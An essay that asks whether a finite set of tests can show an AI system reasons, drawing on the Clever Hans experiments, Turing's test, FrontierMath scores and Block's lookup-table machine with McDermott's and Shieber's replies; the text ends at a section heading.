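# Can a Finite Set of Tests Show That an AI System Reasons?

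## The question, and how AI systems are tested

People usually find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by asking it questions and marking the answers. The number of questions is limited, and the examiner reads the answers without looking inside the system. Someone then reaches a verdict that goes well beyond those questions, such as that the system can do mathematics or that it can reason. A limited set of questions used to reach a verdict is a finite test battery. The problem of how far to trust such a verdict is older than computers, and psychologists in Berlin faced it in 1904 when they examined a horse.

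The horse, Clever Hans, belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, and answered questions by tapping a forefoot. Hans seemed to add, multiply and divide, to read and spell, to know the calendar and to pick the wrong note out of a chord. Thousands of people watched him, including professional trainers, and nobody could find a regular signal. Fraud looked even less likely once the zoologist Carl Georg Schillings got right answers from Hans while von Osten was away. In September a commission of thirteen men reported that it had found no tricks, and many people took this to mean that the horse could think.

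The psychologist Carl Stumpf then ran a longer investigation, in October and November 1904, and put his co-worker Oskar Pfungst in charge of the experiments. The central idea was to ask questions whose answers the questioner did not know, as Pfungst explained in *Clever Hans* (1911), the English translation of his 1907 German book. To test whether Hans could read numerals, the experimenters held up a card that only the horse could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8 per cent of 49 such tests, compared with 98 per cent of 42 tests in which the questioner knew the number. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that nobody could blame the failures on tiredness or strange surroundings. In one run Hans tapped fourteen times for a card that showed an 8, then eight times as soon as von Osten knew the number.

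The results were similar for sums. Von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men repeated each sum knowing the total, Hans got 29 of 31 right.

Tests with large blinders showed that Hans needed to see the questioner. He was right in 6 per cent of the trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89 per cent of those in which he could. Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner bent his head and trunk very slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner jerked his head up very slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners made these movements involuntarily. Once Pfungst had learned to make them on purpose, he could make Hans tap any number he chose without asking a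 question.

Pfungst had reasoned in advance that if Hans gave a right answer that the questioner did not know, it "could be the result of a rational process only". His own results show that this goes too far. He asked Hans on which weekday various dates fell, without knowing the answers himself, and Hans got 4 of 14 right. The horse's keeper happened to be standing nearby and knew those four answers. A questioner's ignorance rules out cues from the questioner, but not from other people present.

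The case of Hans separates three questions that people tend to confuse when a system scores well: whether it answers correctly, whether it would answer correctly in untried conditions, and how it gets its answers. Under ordinary conditions, Hans nearly always answered correctly. In conditions that his admirers had not tried, he would have done so only if someone he could see knew the answer. He got his answers by watching a man's head. A system's performance is what it does on the questions it is actually asked. Its competence is a general capacity to answer correctly across a stated range of questions, including those that nobody has asked. Reasoning concerns how a system gets its answers. On a working definition, a system reasons when it reaches an answer by steps that depend on the structure of the problem and would carry over to new problems with that structure.

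Another thousand sums set by people who knew the totals would only have confirmed that the horse could give correct answers, which nobody disputed. A few dozen trials settled the question because they were ones in which a horse that calculates would behave differently from a horse that watches people for cues.

### Language models and benchmarks

The argument here is mainly about language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text. What a model produces depends on its parameters, which are numbers, often many billions of them. To set these numbers, developers run the model on an enormous body of training text (books, web pages, computer code) and have it predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model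 predicts text well. Developers usually then train it on tasks, such as mathematics problems, and adjust the parameters to favour the kind of attempt that scored well.

A person uses the finished model by giving it a prompt, such as a question. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the surrounding software picks one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the output is complete. Many recent models write a long intermediate text before the final answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought because of what it looks like, but it may or may not record how the model reached its answer.

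Because the software normally picks tokens partly by chance, the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro the same 48 mathematics problems twice, once through the public web application and once through Epoch's own test software. The model solved six each time, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved eight at least once, which means it solved only four both times. The two set-ups may account for some of the difference. Either way, saying that a model can solve a problem may mean only that it sometimes does.

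A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, which evaluators use to compare AI systems. One example is FrontierMath, a set of problems written by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the most difficult take days. The hardest part, Tier 4, now has 43 problems. In the procedure described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the harness, meaning the software around the model, supplies a problem and lets the model think in writing and run computer code, up to a hard limit of 1,000,000 tokens. A model that has used 660,000 tokens must submit an answer with its next message. The answer is a short piece of code that returns a definite mathematical object, often a whole number. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing. The prompt also instructs the model to explain its reasoning before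 it submits, but the explanation earns no points. A score on this test measures performance, and any claim about competence or reasoning has to be inferred from it.

Mathematicians can't tell how often AI systems succeed by collecting their impressive results, because companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. For a while, many people argued from such collections. Outsiders also often can't tell how many attempts a solution took, or how much a human expert steered the search. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, makes these criticisms, largely following a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. A benchmark addresses these problems by fixing the list of problems, the budget and the harness in advance and reporting every result. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that it doesn't prevent contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training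 data.

FrontierMath is a fixed test, meaning that every model gets the same problems regardless of its earlier answers. This allows a clean comparison between systems. In an adaptive test, such as an oral examination, each question may depend on the answers already given. The examiner can follow up a suspicious answer, but two systems may then face quite different questions. Pfungst tested the horse adaptively. He tried blinders after it failed with questioners who did not know the answer, and the results led him to watch von Osten.

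Both kinds of test usually count as black-box evaluation, which means judging a system by its inputs and outputs without inspecting its parameters or internal activity. Outsiders often have no choice, since many companies keep the parameters of their best models private, and even someone who has them sees billions of unlabelled numbers. Black-box tests can still reveal how a system gets its answers. Pfungst found out how the horse Hans got his by changing the conditions one at a time, though he knew nothing about what went on inside the horse's head. But he could also watch the questioner, and he was lucky that the cue was visible.

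The most famous black-box test of a machine is also adaptive. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he found too vague, with a question about a party game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He guessed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

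Five minutes is a short test, and Turing seems to have recognized that a single verdict would be weak evidence. In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, he described a version in which each jury would judge quite a number of times, sometimes facing a real man, so that its members could not simply answer "machine" every time without thinking. Pfungst had already used repeated trials and a comparison case to test the horse, and Turing's proposal brought both into the discussion about machines near its beginning. Unlike a benchmark, Turing's game rewards a machine for resembling a person, so a machine that multiplied large numbers instantly and without error would give itself away.

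### From low scores to high ones

For a long time, sceptics about machine reasoning had an easy case because the machines did badly. Around 2021, researchers at OpenAI were elated when a model scored 55 per cent on a set of school arithmetic problems, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. Children between nine and twelve scored 60 per cent on the same test. A system that failed at simple sums about eggs and change could not reason well under any plausible definition of reasoning.

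Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 show how quickly that argument stopped holding. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. Manifold's prediction-market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, opened the same day, gives 6.25 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini, which would be three problems out of 48. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13 per cent. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 31 per cent for GPT-5.2 Pro, up from a previous best of 19. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro.

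In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the problem set after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4 it corrected twelve problems and removed seven. On the corrected set GPT-5.5 scored about 75 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88, as The Decoder reported in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. The Japanese technology site ASCII.jp, in *The astonishing evolution of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, gives its score as 97.6 per cent, which would correspond to 40 right answers on the 41 unpublished problems. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this up to 98. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that within days Astra had also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved, and that Epoch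 AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best systems.

The first and last scores in this climb are not quite comparable, because nineteen of the original 50 problems turned out to need repair or removal. A model that answers a faulty problem correctly may well get a zero for it, so some of the jump from 38 to 75 per cent probably reflects a better test rather than better models. But faulty problems cannot explain most of the climb. Even if all nineteen had been impossible to get right, o4-mini's three correct answers would have come from about 31 sound problems, which would raise its score only to about 10 per cent, far below 97.6.

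Nobody now points to low scores on Tier 4, so the dispute is now about what the high scores show. When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on the model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that can learn and reason as people do. Independent researchers and benchmark makers accepted the record scores but attributed them more to heavy optimisation of the prompts than to general intelligence, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

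Part of the disagreement is about how well a system's scores on one kind of test predict its performance on others. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index with separate scales for mathematics and software engineering. Astra holds the record on the mathematics scale, but Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trails Claude Fable 5.1 on the software engineering scale, by 164 to 167. This small gap hardly suggests that Astra is helpless outside mathematics. Its performance drops more sharply within mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Astra scored 3 per cent on the 68 problems of FrontierMath Erdős, and that four other systems scored zero.

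Those 68 problems were all open in August 2026, so no mathematician was known to have solved them, and failing to settle an open conjecture does not show that a person cannot reason. The 3 per cent therefore does not revive the old sceptical argument. A sceptic who wants to resist the inference from 97.6 per cent needs a different kind of argument, which accepts that the answers are right but explains their origin in another way. Stored solutions would be one such explanation. Philosophers have taken this idea to its extreme by imagining a machine that stores a reply for every conversation anyone could have with it.

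## What it means to say that a system reasons

Stored solutions would count against a high score if by "reasons" the examiner means that the system works out its answers, but not if the examiner means only that it answers well, whatever the question.

The ordinary meaning of "reasoning" does not settle what it means to say that a system reasons. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) collects definitions, most of which amount to thinking logically about something to reach a conclusion, and finds that what people mean by reasoning "is not clear at all". Defining reasoning as a kind of thinking also helps little with a machine, since anyone who doubts that it reasons will also doubt that it thinks.

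Most claims that a system reasons draw on three accounts of reasoning. On the behavioural account, reasoning is a disposition or capacity to answer sensibly, whatever the question. On the process account, reasoning means reaching answers by the right kind of process, so two systems could give exactly the same answers although only one of them reasons. On the graded account, reasoning comes in degrees and differs by domain, so a system may have much more of it in algebra than in planning a journey.

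### Answering sensibly, whatever the question

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block builds the best version of the behavioural account he can, then rejects it. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than somebody else.

The crudest behaviourist definition says that a system is intelligent if it passes Turing's test. This makes the test infallible by definition, so it would make no sense to ask whether a machine had passed by luck or failed because of a blown fuse. Behaviourists can avoid this problem by defining intelligence as a disposition to pass. A disposition is a fact about what something would do. A glass is brittle if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Block describes a disposition, to a first approximation, as a possibly infinite set of conditionals: if input *i*₁ occurs, the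 system produces output *o*₁; if *i*₂, then *o*₂; and so on. Passing a test is then good but fallible evidence of the disposition.

Block also removes the human judge, because people are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words such as "father" and returning stock replies. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A judge can also wrongly reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like. So Block supposes, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without relying on a judge. Intelligence then becomes the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks no examiner thought of making.

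Requiring a disposition to reply sensibly would exclude some people who can reason. A paralysed person isn't disposed to reply to anything, and someone who finds it useful to play the fool isn't disposed to reply sensibly. Block therefore requires only a capacity, which he describes with conditionals that also mention the system's internal state: if the system is in state *s* and input *i* occurs, it produces output *o*. The state might include working vocal cords and a wish to cooperate for a person, or only intact fuses for a machine.

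A definition of a capacity has to specify which internal states are allowed, or everything will have every capacity. Block's example is Jimmy Carter, who could bear children if surgeons gave him a womb but does not have the capacity to bear them. Similarly, a developer might be able to retrain a weak language model until it solved hard geometry problems, but this would not show that the model could solve them before the retraining.

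In this scheme, competence is the capacity to do a stated range of tasks, such as solving linear equations in one unknown. A competent system can fail a test because the test conditions hide its competence, and a system can also pass without being competent.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make an argument close to the behavioural account in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that "by reasonable standards" there are already artificial systems with general intelligence. But people can rely on behaviour as evidence of intelligence without holding that intelligence consists in behaviour, just as doctors diagnose measles from a rash without thinking that the rash is the disease.

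If the behavioural account is right, testing for reasoning is fairly simple, because the claim that a system reasons is about its answers across some range of questions, and a set of tests samples those answers. The examiner must still check that the sample is large and varied enough, but how the system produced the answers matters only if a different way of producing them would lead to bad answers to other questions.

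### What a model can do if it "tries"

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), adapt an old analysis of human ability, on which a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. In their version, a model has a capability if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at the task when it "tries". These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the software that turns the model's probabilities into text. We can't infer them from the conditions that matter for a person, such as her wishes and vocal cords. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts Harding and Sharadin's analysis.

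The condition about trying excludes coincidences. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it has not added the two numbers. Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to do a task when its output is best explained by being directed at that task. Trying in this sense requires no will or effort, and they take no position on whether it is "really" trying.

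They suggest testing the explanation by changing the input in two ways. A relevant change alters the problem. If 23 becomes 24, a model that is adding should give a different output, while a model following the instruction to output 57 will give 57 again. An irrelevant change alters only the wording, for example by asking for "the sum of" the two numbers. A model that is adding should then give the same output, while a model picking random numbers between 50 and 60 will probably give a different one. A model whose answer is always one too low, however the user phrases the sum, is trying to add but doing it badly. The examiner discards the outputs that were not attempts and marks the rest.

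An examiner could abuse this procedure by saying that the model wasn't trying whenever it failed, and then no failure could refute a claim of competence. Harding and Sharadin therefore want the examiner to decide in advance how to test for trying, and they distrust claims about a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions. The test also can't be applied to some tasks, such as translation, where any change to the input may be relevant.

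A harder case is a model trained so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt will make it try to write any. Most people would say it has lost the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin aren't sure that this conditional is definitely true or false, because their standard for trying is so low. One repair they mention is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. For a model that produces text, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.

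Their test also can't distinguish between two activities that produce the same outputs in all conditions. They accept this, and add that deciding what best explains an output may require looking inside the model. An analysis that does so is no longer purely behavioural.

Harding and Sharadin's example of Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries, shows most clearly how far their account of capability moves towards the process account. Kevin's success is no evidence of skill if he has seen these particular vases before and remembers the labels, or if he is sorting them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Unfamiliar vases would expose the first problem, and a forgery in good condition would expose the second. But if Kevin has memorised every Ming vase there is, Harding and Sharadin think it fair to say that he can detect forgeries. That seems right about the capability,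 but it would be odd to add that Kevin reasons his way to his verdicts.

### The right kind of process

Block calls his view psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the internal information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could be alike in all their actual and possible behaviour, including their dispositions and capacities, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. His main argument uses an imagined machine that looks up a stored reply to everything anyone types.

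AI researchers also often define reasoning as a process. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) defines it as the process of drawing conclusions from available information. The paper distinguishes reasoning performance, which is mostly how often the conclusions are right, from "reasoning behaviour", which is how the system reaches them. The second term is confusing because it includes the underlying mechanisms, which a behaviourist leaves out.

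One worry about the process account is that it will favour minds like ours. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) argues that intelligence can't be a mechanism, because people may have very different brains without differing in intelligence. Block agrees that such differences needn't matter. He imagines Martians who behave just as people do but whose underlying psychological mechanisms differ from ours. He compares the difference to that between two machines for drawing inferences from English sentences. One applies rules to the sentences directly, while the other first translates them into an artificial language that displays their logical form. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from such a difference that the Martians are not intelligent.

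The argument in *Extended Intelligence* counts against identifying intelligence with one mechanism, but not against Block's psychologism, which allows intelligent behaviour to come from different kinds of process and requires only that at least one kind not qualify as intelligent. Block admits that he can say little about what qualifies, beyond a certain "richness" of processing, but replies that he doesn't need to. Anyone could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive without having a better definition.

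This reply is enough to refute a definition, but an examiner needs to know which processes to exclude. One suggestion is that next-token prediction is the wrong kind of process. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes language models as generating text from token distributions rather than carrying out symbolic reasoning. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, think that arguments from the simplicity of the training objective rest on misconceptions about optimisation. They use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Their point seems right, because the training objective specifies the problem but not the procedure. A model that gives a high probability to "57" after "23 + 34 =" might have found the answer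 by adding or by retrieving it, and both would count as next-token prediction.

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) describe two processes that can produce right answers without reasoning. The first is memorisation, in which a model reproduces a sequence of tokens almost exactly as it occurred earlier, so even fairly small changes to the wording can make it fail. One of their example questions is what to call the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A person who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" can hardly work it out from the question, so a right answer mostly shows recall.

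The other process is reliance on learned associations, which they call "comprehension", although the word usually means more than this. It still works when a question is paraphrased. In their example, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include a race track, the desert and "populated areas". The association between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick the right option. Mondorf and Plank's survey concluded that the models of its day, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, tended to rely on surface patterns of this sort, but that finding can't be assumed to apply to current models.

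Nwadike and colleagues treat reasoning as a search. The system starts from a problem *x* and passes through intermediate states *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. At each step it selects the next operation based on its current state, and it stops at the first state that satisfies a stopping condition. Which steps it takes, and how many, therefore depend on the problem. Following a fixed recipe, such as "apply *f*₂, then *f*₁, then *f*₃", does not count as reasoning, however many steps the recipe has. Because final answers reveal little about how the system chose its steps or when to stop, Nwadike and colleagues want examiners to assess the intermediate steps as well.

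They also point out that the same question can call for different processes in different systems. A model that has seen three school arithmetic problems of a certain type may have to reason about the fourth, but after ten thousand it may need only something like muscle memory. Whether a question tests reasoning therefore depends partly on what the system answering it has seen before.

### Reasoning by degrees and by domain

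Many researchers divide reasoning up rather than treating it as something that a system either does or doesn't do. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) separates embodied reasoning, which depends on interaction with a physical environment, from reasoning that needs no body. It divides the second kind into formal reasoning, which follows explicit rules, and informal reasoning, which relies on intuitive judgement. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight capabilities for each of a group of AI systems. Language and memory for facts are among the strongest, and instrumental reasoning and action planning are among the weakest. The systems differ in overall level, but their capabilities rank in much the same order.

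A single score can hide differences between kinds of reasoning. Suppose one system scores 95, 90 and 25 per cent on tests of algebra, logic and planning, and another scores 70 per cent on all three. Both average 70 per cent, but the first is much worse at planning, which matters to someone who wants help planning a journey.

*Position* (2025) describes a statistical model from educational testing that represents a test-taker as a list of separate skills. For example, the question "3 + 4 − 1" requires both addition and subtraction. Someone with the required skills answers correctly with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance of a slip. Someone without them gets the right answer some other way with probability *g*. This probability is a quarter for a blind guess among four options, but close to 1 for a system that has memorised the answer, and the question then provides almost no evidence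 about the skills.

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that a capability gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations. In the psychological theory he borrows, reasoning is a weighted combination of narrower tasks, such as continuing number sequences and judging syllogisms. The theory also predicts, for example, that reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and have little to do with emotional intelligence scores. A reasoning benchmark needs sensible questions, and its scores also have to fit these predictions. Some studies suggest that language models can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either the tests are poor or the theory, which describes human abilities, doesn't fit language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect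 the tests first.

On the graded account, a battery of tests can establish a profile of a system's reasoning, and being good at olympiad problems is not enough to conclude that the system reasons. But this account does not replace the other two, because it still needs a definition of what a system can have more or less of. Freiesleben contrasts his view with a causal one, on which a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in the system and differences in it cause the differences in scores. He thinks this demands too much for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for them to possess reasoning rather than exhibit the behaviour associated with it. Someone who holds the process account will reply that they want to know whether a system possesses reasoning or only exhibits that behaviour.

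### A calculator, a pupil and a chess player

A pocket calculator has no general disposition to reply sensibly, because it accepts only arithmetic. But if the stated range is arithmetic, the calculator is more competent than any human, and the behavioural account implies that it reasons about arithmetic. A defender of the account can require a wider range, but then has to specify how wide it must be.

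The process account does not easily exclude the calculator. Consider a machine that divides 96 by 4 through repeated subtraction. It subtracts 4 from 9 twice, leaving 1, then brings down the 6 to make 16 and subtracts 4 four times, leaving 0. The two counts give 24, after seven steps. Dividing 84 by 4 in the same way takes four steps. The remainder determines whether the machine subtracts again or brings down a digit, so both the choice of steps and their number depend on the problem. Read literally, the formal definition in *Measuring AI Reasoning* therefore includes this machine. The guide also refers informally to searching for a connection between concepts, which might exclude the calculator, but a test for having concepts is no easier to devise than a test for reasoning.

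The working definition requires only that a system's steps depend on the problem's structure and carry over to new problems, so a calculator also meets it. This is acceptable as long as any claim that a system reasons states which kinds of problems it covers. A calculator reasons about sums, in an undemanding sense, but this does not show that it reasons about anything else.

Suppose a pupil has learned to divide by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying, without knowing why this works. Her classmate has memorized the answers to the twenty exercises in the book. Both get full marks on those exercises, but only she can solve problems with new fractions, because her procedure still works. She reasons about such divisions by the working definition, but not by the definition in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, because she follows a fixed recipe. A teacher could distinguish her from a pupil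 who understands division by asking how many half-litre glasses a three-litre jug will fill. The answer is six, but nothing in the question indicates that her rule applies.

Block's chess player is harder to classify. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second, and plays brilliantly against both. He copies each of the first grandmaster's moves against the second, and each of the second's replies against the first, a method he read about in a comic book. Since he plays opposite sides of the same game, he will always either draw both or win one and lose one, which an observer of both boards might eventually notice.

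Jones relies on grandmasters for his chess moves, roughly as the horse Clever Hans relied on people for his taps. Block uses him to answer the complaint that psychologism merely gives "intelligent" a new meaning. We already stop admiring Jones's play when we learn how he does it, so the ordinary concept of intelligence must allow for good performance that misleads. But Jones does not refute the behavioural account. His play would collapse without one of the grandmasters, so a behaviourist can say that he never had the capacity to play well. Block similarly says that a two-way radio gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end, but has no capacity of its own to produce them.

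If the claim is only that Jones would go on producing strong moves in games arranged like this one, a run of such games supports it well, and his method does not matter. On the behavioural account, a set of tests need only support a generalisation about answers across the stated range, while on the process account it must also rule out other processes that could have produced the same answers. A hundred more pairs of games against grandmasters would not rule out Jones's method, but a single game against one of them probably would.

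## The machine that has memorised every conversation

To refute the behavioural account, Block needed something that has no intelligence but, unlike Jones the chess player, really has the capacity to answer well. His example is a machine that stores its half of every possible conversation. Philosophers call it Blockhead, or the Aunt Bertha machine.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the AI pioneer John McCarthy sketched the idea in 1956, before Block's paper. They saw that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without matching our ordinary idea of it. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes the passage in a footnote.

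### How the machine works

Suppose the test lasts an hour and the judge and the machine take turns typing one sentence. Nobody can type more than a certain amount in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a very large team of programmers who go through them all and keep those in which the second speaker always says something sensible. To make the machine convincing, the team chooses one personality, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, and writes what that person would say.

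The machine only searches these conversations and copies replies from them. The judge types a sentence, *A*. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with *A*, picks one at random and types its second sentence, *B*. When the judge types *C*, the machine finds the conversations that begin with *A*, *B* and *C*, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way for an hour.

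Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one prepared reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. In an example from Drew McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the judge types "It's so sunny today" and the machine follows that branch to the reply "Gee, the forecast was for rain." That reply leads to a new branch for each thing the judge could type next. The tree takes much less space than the list because conversations that begin the same way share one copy of their beginning.

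Block argues that such a machine is logically possible. It would reply sensibly to anything a judge could type in an hour, including things that no judge will type, so it has the capacity that behaviourists equate with intelligence. Programmers could build a similar machine for a test of any other fixed length. But once we know how it works, we can see that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit it shows is its programmers'. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

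Block thinks that if developers give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, not theirs, just as ours is our own despite the efforts of our parents. But if the conversation machine makes a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come together by cosmic accident, without any programmers, because all it does is search a list.

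A judge could try to beat the machine by choosing the length of the test at random, since the programmers must know how long a conversation to prepare for. Block replies that people have a limit too, because few could pass a test lasting ninety years and nobody could pass one lasting five hundred. A behaviourist might say that people would go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died. Block accepts that this is probably true, but it is a claim about the mechanisms inside people, and behaviourism rules out appealing to those.

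So far the machine can only type, and a behaviourist might look for intelligence in the rest of what people do. Block thinks a table could produce that behaviour too. He imagines Martians whose eyes send their brains a series of black-and-white dot pictures, like those in a newspaper. Nobody would call the Martians unintelligent for having such eyes, but only a finite number of these sequences can occur in a given time. Programmers could therefore, in principle, list every sequence and store a suitable movement for each. A robot with this table would act as sensibly as a Martian in every situation, so Block concludes that no behavioural capacity is sufficient for intelligence.

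### Whether the table could be intelligent after all

McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, thinks nearly everyone has accepted the toaster comparison too quickly. He supposes that someone has written an accurate computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether the model has conscious experiences. The program runs a loop in which it reads what the judge has typed, works out a reply using a store of beliefs, types the reply and updates the beliefs.

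Software that translates programs into machine instructions often speeds them up by "unrolling" a loop, which means writing out its repetitions one after another. Since the test lasts only an hour, an engineer with unlimited space could unroll the whole of Aunt Bertha's loop. The judge's possible remarks are also finite in number, so the engineer could make a separate branch for each one and calculate the program's reply in advance. The store of beliefs gradually becomes unnecessary. The program once stored the name of Aunt Bertha's husband, Herb, in one place, but now the answer "Herb" appears in a vast number of branches. The result is equivalent to Block's table.

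None of these steps changes how the program behaves, and McDermott finds no plausible point at which it stops being intelligent. He concludes that if the original model had beliefs and other mental states, so does the table. He thinks people miss this because they imagine the simple lookup procedure as a person, who would understand nothing, instead of considering the table as a whole.

This probably does not rescue the table. A series of small steps can turn one kind of thing into another even if nobody can say where the change happened, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. The unrolling also does the model's thinking before the test begins, because the engineer's software has to work out the model's reply to a remark before it can fill in that branch.

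McDermott would disqualify the table if a team of actors had recorded Aunt Bertha's replies to every possible remark, because, he says, the judge would really be talking to the actors after a delay. By the same standard, a table made from the model's replies is a recording of the model. The working definition of reasoning requires steps that depend on the structure of the problem. By this definition, the finished table does not reason during the test, because it treats every question the same way, matching the text so far and reading out the next entry.

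McDermott's argument does show that a complete table would be strange evidence against the value of behavioural tests. Barring an extraordinary coincidence, something must have reasoned about every conversation in the table to produce it. A judge who inferred reasoning from the replies would be wrong only about where and when it took place.

### The objection from size

Block considers the objection that the table would be far too big. He starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and assumes that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree branches only at the judge's fifty sentences, but that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

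McDermott's count is higher because he lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time. Even if nearly all the words must come from a list of 10,000 common ones, he gets about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn. He puts the total for fifty turns at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ branches, though his figures imply rather more.

Block's main reply is that the machine only has to be logically possible. Behaviourists meant to define what intelligence is, and a single conceivable exception refutes such a definition, however unlikely anyone is to meet one. He also suggests that the machine might not break the laws of nature. If matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes could fit in a space the size of a head, and creatures the size of electrons could do the recording.

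A more interesting version of the objection comes from AI research. Two of the field's founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each added step multiplies the work by, say, ten. The philosopher Daniel Dennett therefore favoured amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to reply sensibly in a way that avoids this explosion.

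Block replies that anyone who adds this condition has given up behaviourism, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system. He also finds it ambiguous. If a system only has to delay the explosion until the test is over, some variant of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may only delay it too. Finally, he imagines a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. The computer solves the same equations over and over, so a longer conversation need not cause an explosion, yet Block doubts that it is intelligent.

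Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, states the condition in terms of storage because the table in Block's machine grows exponentially. A system is compact if it can produce the right answers without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the question or conversation. Shieber doesn't think this condition is ad hoc, because it is a precise way of saying that the system has not memorised its answers. It also avoids the worry about people, who may well search inefficiently, since nobody seriously supposes that a brain stores a separate reply to every possible conversation. But the particle calculator could be compact, so anyone who thinks it unintelligent will want a further condition.

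Block is right that compactness is an internal property of a system. Shieber replies that a test can still reveal it, if we make some very weak assumptions about physics.

### How much conversation would fit in the universe

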